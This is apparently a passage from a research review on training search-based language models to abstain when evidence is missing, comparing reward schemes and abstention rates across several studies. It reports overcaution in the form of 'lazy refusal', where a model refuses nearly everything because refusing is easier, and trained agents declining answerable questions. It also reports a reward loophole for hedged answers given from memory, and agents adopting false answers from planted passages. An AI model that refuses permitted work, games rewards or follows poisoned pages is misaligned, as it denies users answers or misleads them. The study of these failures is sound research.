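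Yang, Zeng and Li (2026), in *EchoSpec*, measured how training with Search-R1's method affects abstention. They started with questions that require combining facts from several articles and a collection of 21 million passages. They removed the passages that gave the answers, then searched repeatedly for any they had missed and removed those too. With a prompt that allowed abstention, the untrained model Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 47% of these questions. After 100 steps of training, it abstained on 3% to 14%, depending on the run.

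Seven search agents released by other teams abstained on at most 0.2% of the same questions, partly because their usual prompts offer no explicit way to abstain. When Yang and colleagues gave Search-R1 a prompt that offered one, it abstained on 36.6%. But it also abstained on 30.2% of questions whose evidence was still in the collection, so its abstentions depended only weakly on whether the evidence was there.

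In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a similar loss of abstention in models that receive retrieved passages. One of their reward schemes gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including abstaining. Another differs only in giving 0 for abstaining. The table shows average percentages over four question sets for Llama 3.1 8B with retrieval.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
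|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 |
| Imitating correct answers | 41.1 | 58.9 | 0.0 |
| Human feedback (RLHF) | 42.9 | 49.6 | 7.5 |
| Reward with two values | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 |
| Reward with three values | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 |

The two-valued reward produced the most correct answers and reduced the number of wrong ones, so a developer who tested only answerable questions might see no problem. But the model also almost stopped abstaining, and any year it gives for an invented festival is wrong.

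RLHF trains a model towards the answers people prefer, so it could discourage abstention if people prefer full answers. Here the effect was small, with abstention falling from 8.2% to 7.5% for Llama and from 14.9% to 12.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. These figures measure the effect of RLHF as a whole, so they do not isolate the effect of a preference for full answers.

Comparisons of finished models are less clear. With search, the reasoning model o4-mini abstained on 49.2% of Xie and colleagues' unanswerable questions, compared with 47.6% for GPT-4o-mini. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B abstained less than the ordinary version, 51.2% compared with 52.5%. These models differ in much more than the rewards used to train them, so these small gaps are weak evidence about the effects of training.

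### Rewarding abstention

TruthRL's three-valued reward corresponds to L = 1, so guessing has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the guess is more likely right than wrong. Compared with the two-valued reward, it cut wrong answers by 28.9 percentage points and correct ones by 7.8. TruthRL trains the model by comparing several responses to the same question. If one response abstains and another invents an answer, the two-valued reward gives both −1, so the model doesn't learn to prefer abstaining. The three-valued reward scores the abstention higher. The four question sets are general, and none focuses on invented names or near matches.

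The size of the penalty can matter less than you would expect from the formula. Many training methods, including the one used for TruthRL, subtract the group's average score from each response's score and then divide by the group's standard deviation. Suppose one of four responses abstains and scores 0, while the other three are wrong and score −L. The average is −3L/4 and the standard deviation is √3L/4. After the adjustment, the abstention scores √3, or about 1.73, and each wrong answer scores about −0.58, whatever the value of L. Yang and colleagues prove that L cancels out in any group made up only of wrong answers and abstentions. When they used the adjustment with L = 0.1, their model was abstaining on 61% to 79% of answerable questions within 50 steps. Their own method therefore does not divide by the standard deviation.

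Another option is to leave wrong answers at 0 and give abstention a reward r of its own, so that guessing pays when p is above r. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, set r separately for each question in a method called AWA-RL. They first estimate p₀, the share of attempts on which an earlier version of the model answered correctly, and then use:

r = 1 − p₀^γ

The exponent γ, called the "courage" factor in the paper, controls how readily the model attempts hard questions. At the preferred value of 0.2, r is 0.13 for a question the earlier model got right half the time and 0.37 for one it got right a tenth of the time. Guessing and abstaining have the same expected reward when the chance of success is about one in four. A further adjustment lowers r when the model refuses more than expected and raises it when the model refuses less.

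The researchers compared this method with simpler ones on three sets of answerable questions. Some models began reinforcement learning directly, while others first imitated 5,000 searches by a stronger model. Figures are percentages, and the wrong-answer column is 100 minus the other two.

| Starting point | Training method | Correct | Refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | No reward for refusing | 49.3 | 1.7 | 49.0 |
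| Direct | Fixed r = 0.05 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 0.1 |
| Direct | 30% unanswerable questions | 30.5 | 52.2 | 17.3 |
| After imitation | No reward for refusing | 55.2 | 1.2 | 43.6 |
| After imitation | Fixed r = 0.20 | 48.8 | 23.9 | 27.3 |
| After imitation | 30% unanswerable questions | 55.7 | 1.8 | 42.5 |
| After imitation | AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9 | 19.2 | 27.9 |

With a fixed reward of 0.05 for refusing, the model that started directly refused almost everything, although it should have tried any question it had more than a 5% chance of getting right. Zhang and colleagues call this "lazy refusal": refusing is much easier than completing a multi-step search, so the model learns to refuse first. The 5% threshold is the best rule for a model that knows its chances, but training may settle on something much worse.

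AWA-RL made slightly more errors than the fixed reward of 0.20 (27.9% against 27.3%), but its share of correct answers was 4.1 percentage points higher. Its tests contained no invented names and were not designed around near matches. Its training data also left out questions that the model failed on every attempt, because they contributed little to learning. A question about the founding year of an invented festival would always fall into that group.

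*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar trade-off without search. On mathematics problems, moderate rewards for saying "I don't know" reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly for larger models.

### Creating examples of missing evidence

A model also needs training questions for which abstaining is correct. Song, Sim and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*, made such questions for their Trust-Align method. They paired real questions with documents that resembled the ones containing the answer but did not help answer them. The preferred response is a refusal such as "I couldn't find an answer to your question in the search results". This is close to reporting that nothing was found, but it does not state which name the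 assistant searched for.

The training set has 19,000 pairs of responses, each with a preferred response and a worse one taken from a model's actual mistakes. Training makes the preferred response more likely relative to the worse one. For a version of Llama 3 8B, Song and colleagues report gains of 23.87%, 47.95% and 45.77% in correct refusals on three question sets, compared with FRONT, a method that trains models to cite their sources. The similar but unhelpful documents resemble what a search for Melbourne Screams would return, but the questions are about real subjects and the tests do not measure whether models conflate similar names.

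Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, use several different search methods to collect passages for each question. For half of the resulting examples they make sure the supporting passages are present, and for the other half they replace them with distracting ones. The model must then choose between two paths, either quoting the evidence and answering or stating that the evidence is insufficient. A response earns:

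- 0.5 points for the correct format.
- 1 further point for the correct path.
- A content score C for how well the quoted evidence and answer match the correct ones, but only if it correctly chose to answer from the evidence.

If s is the chance that the evidence is sufficient, answering gives a higher expected reward when s(1 + C) is greater than 1 − s, or when s is above 1 / (2 + C). With a content score (C) of 1, for example, the model should answer whenever it thinks s is above one in three, so the reward favours answering.

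The reward also has a gap that matters for invented names. It does not score an answer that the model may still give from memory after stating that the evidence is insufficient. A reply that said "The retrieved text is insufficient, but the festival started in 2009" could earn full marks for its path. The test also counts such a reply as correct because it contains a warning.

The table shows the percentage of correct responses on QASPER, a set of questions about research papers, and HotpotQA, a set about Wikipedia articles. ARENA is a method that rewards answers and evidence but has no provision for missing evidence.

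| Model and training | QASPER, evidence present | QASPER, evidence missing | HotpotQA, evidence present | HotpotQA, evidence missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, prompt only | 78.8 | 42.2 | 89.5 | 60.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARENA | 73.5 | 20.7 | 90.5 | 38.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRACE | 74.3 | 74.9 | 91.6 | 66.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompt only | 70.6 | 30.7 | 27.4 | 89.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GRACE | 70.1 | 74.5 | 88.9 | 44.6 |
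| Trust-Align 8B | 9.7 | 97.6 | 22.6 | 88.7 |

In the first three rows, which cover the same model, ARENA's reward made it worse at recognising missing evidence, while GRACE made it better, especially on research papers. On HotpotQA, Llama declined most questions before training, including those it could have answered. After GRACE training, it answers well but misses more than half of the cases with missing evidence. Prompts may explain some of the differences, since the untrained models received worked examples and the GRACE models did not. GRACE's tests contained no invented names either, and its distracting passages covered related material without testing similar names directly.

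Yang and colleagues also trained agents to abstain, using a method named EchoSpec. The model first imitates example searches, including 246 that end in abstention after at least three queries. This helps prevent an agent from claiming that it found nothing when it hardly looked. Reinforcement learning follows, with the supporting evidence deleted in a quarter of the altered cases:

| Outcome | Reward |
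|---|---|
| Correct answer, with the supporting passage found | 1 |
| Abstention when the evidence is deleted | 1 |
| Correct answer, without the supporting passage | 0.25 |
| Abstention when the evidence is available | 0 |
| Wrong answer | −0.1 |

The penalty is small, so once the agent has the supporting passage, answering raises the expected reward if the chance of being correct is above about 9%. Without that passage, a correct answer is worth only 0.25 and the threshold rises to about 29%. Even so, removing the penalty lowered abstention on questions with deleted evidence from 39.6% to 20.6% in comparable runs.

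Untrained Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 49.2% of the questions with deleted evidence. Training that rewarded only correct answers reduced this to 1.4%, while training with EchoSpec reduced it to an average of 37.6% over three runs. EchoSpec raised Llama 3.1 8B's abstention rate from 5.0% to 52.5%. The questions were about real subjects and did not use invented or deliberately similar names.

### Refusing questions the model could answer

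Training can also teach a model to refuse too much. On QASPER, Trust-Align 8B recognised almost every case of missing evidence, but it answered fewer than one in ten questions correctly when the evidence was provided. Asked about a small real festival, it might decline to give the founding year even when given the festival's own page. That is a milder error than falsely denying that the festival exists.

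EchoSpec's agents refused less but still too often. The Qwen agent abstained on 27.8% of questions with intact evidence, and the Llama agent on 25.0%. Some of these refusals were reasonable, because the agent had not found the evidence. On seven standard question sets, the Llama agent declined 33.7% of questions. A version of the same model trained only to give correct answers got 19.6% of those declined questions right, so roughly four in five refusals were on questions that version got wrong.

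### Missing evidence of an unfamiliar kind

How researchers create the unanswerable examples affects what a model learns. In the simplest version of GRACE's data, half the questions come with only supporting passages and the other half with random distracting ones. The difference is easy to spot, so a model can learn a shortcut. Training on this version lowered correct abstention on HotpotQA from 66.2% to 59.8%. Using only one search method to collect the passages lowered it to 62.3%.

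An abstention habit may also fail to carry over to a different search setup. When Yang and colleagues tested the released AWA-RL model, it refused none of the questions with deleted evidence. It had trained with up to 20 turns of searching, but this test allowed only four searches. On one of the two test sets, the model tried to run a fifth search in 59.6% of cases and guessed wrongly in another 26.8%. The search limit therefore partly explains the lack of refusals, but a user whose assistant stopped there would still not have been told that nothing was found.

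Questions about invented names differ from all these training examples. When the answer to a question about a real festival is deleted, other passages may still mention the festival, so the model can learn to notice that a particular fact is missing. A search for the invented festival Melbourne Screams finds nothing about it, but returns a page that gives a founding year for the Melbourne Short Film Festival. A model that has learned only to check whether the passages contain a year may accept that year, 2018, as the answer. Training examples that pair invented names with pages about near matches would address this more directly, as long as the set also included small real festivals.

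Planted pages can also leave an agent without the evidence it needs. *EchoSpec* includes tests in which eight passages repeat a false answer while the true evidence stays in the collection. The Qwen agent trained with EchoSpec switched to the false answer on 28.9% of questions it had previously answered correctly, compared with 67.7% for the version rewarded only for correct answers. The improvement depended heavily on finding the true passage. When the agent missed that passage, it switched on 31.9% of questions if the false passages came from the model that had written its training examples, and on 57.0% if they came from an unfamiliar model. It abstained on 30.6% of questions in the first case and 15.2% in the second. The two test sets also used different questions, so the difference in writing may not explain the whole gap.

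When a planted page gives 2009 as the first year of Melbourne Screams, an invented festival, the agent has no true passage to find. The closest test would combine false passages with deleted evidence, but none of the ten conditions did so.
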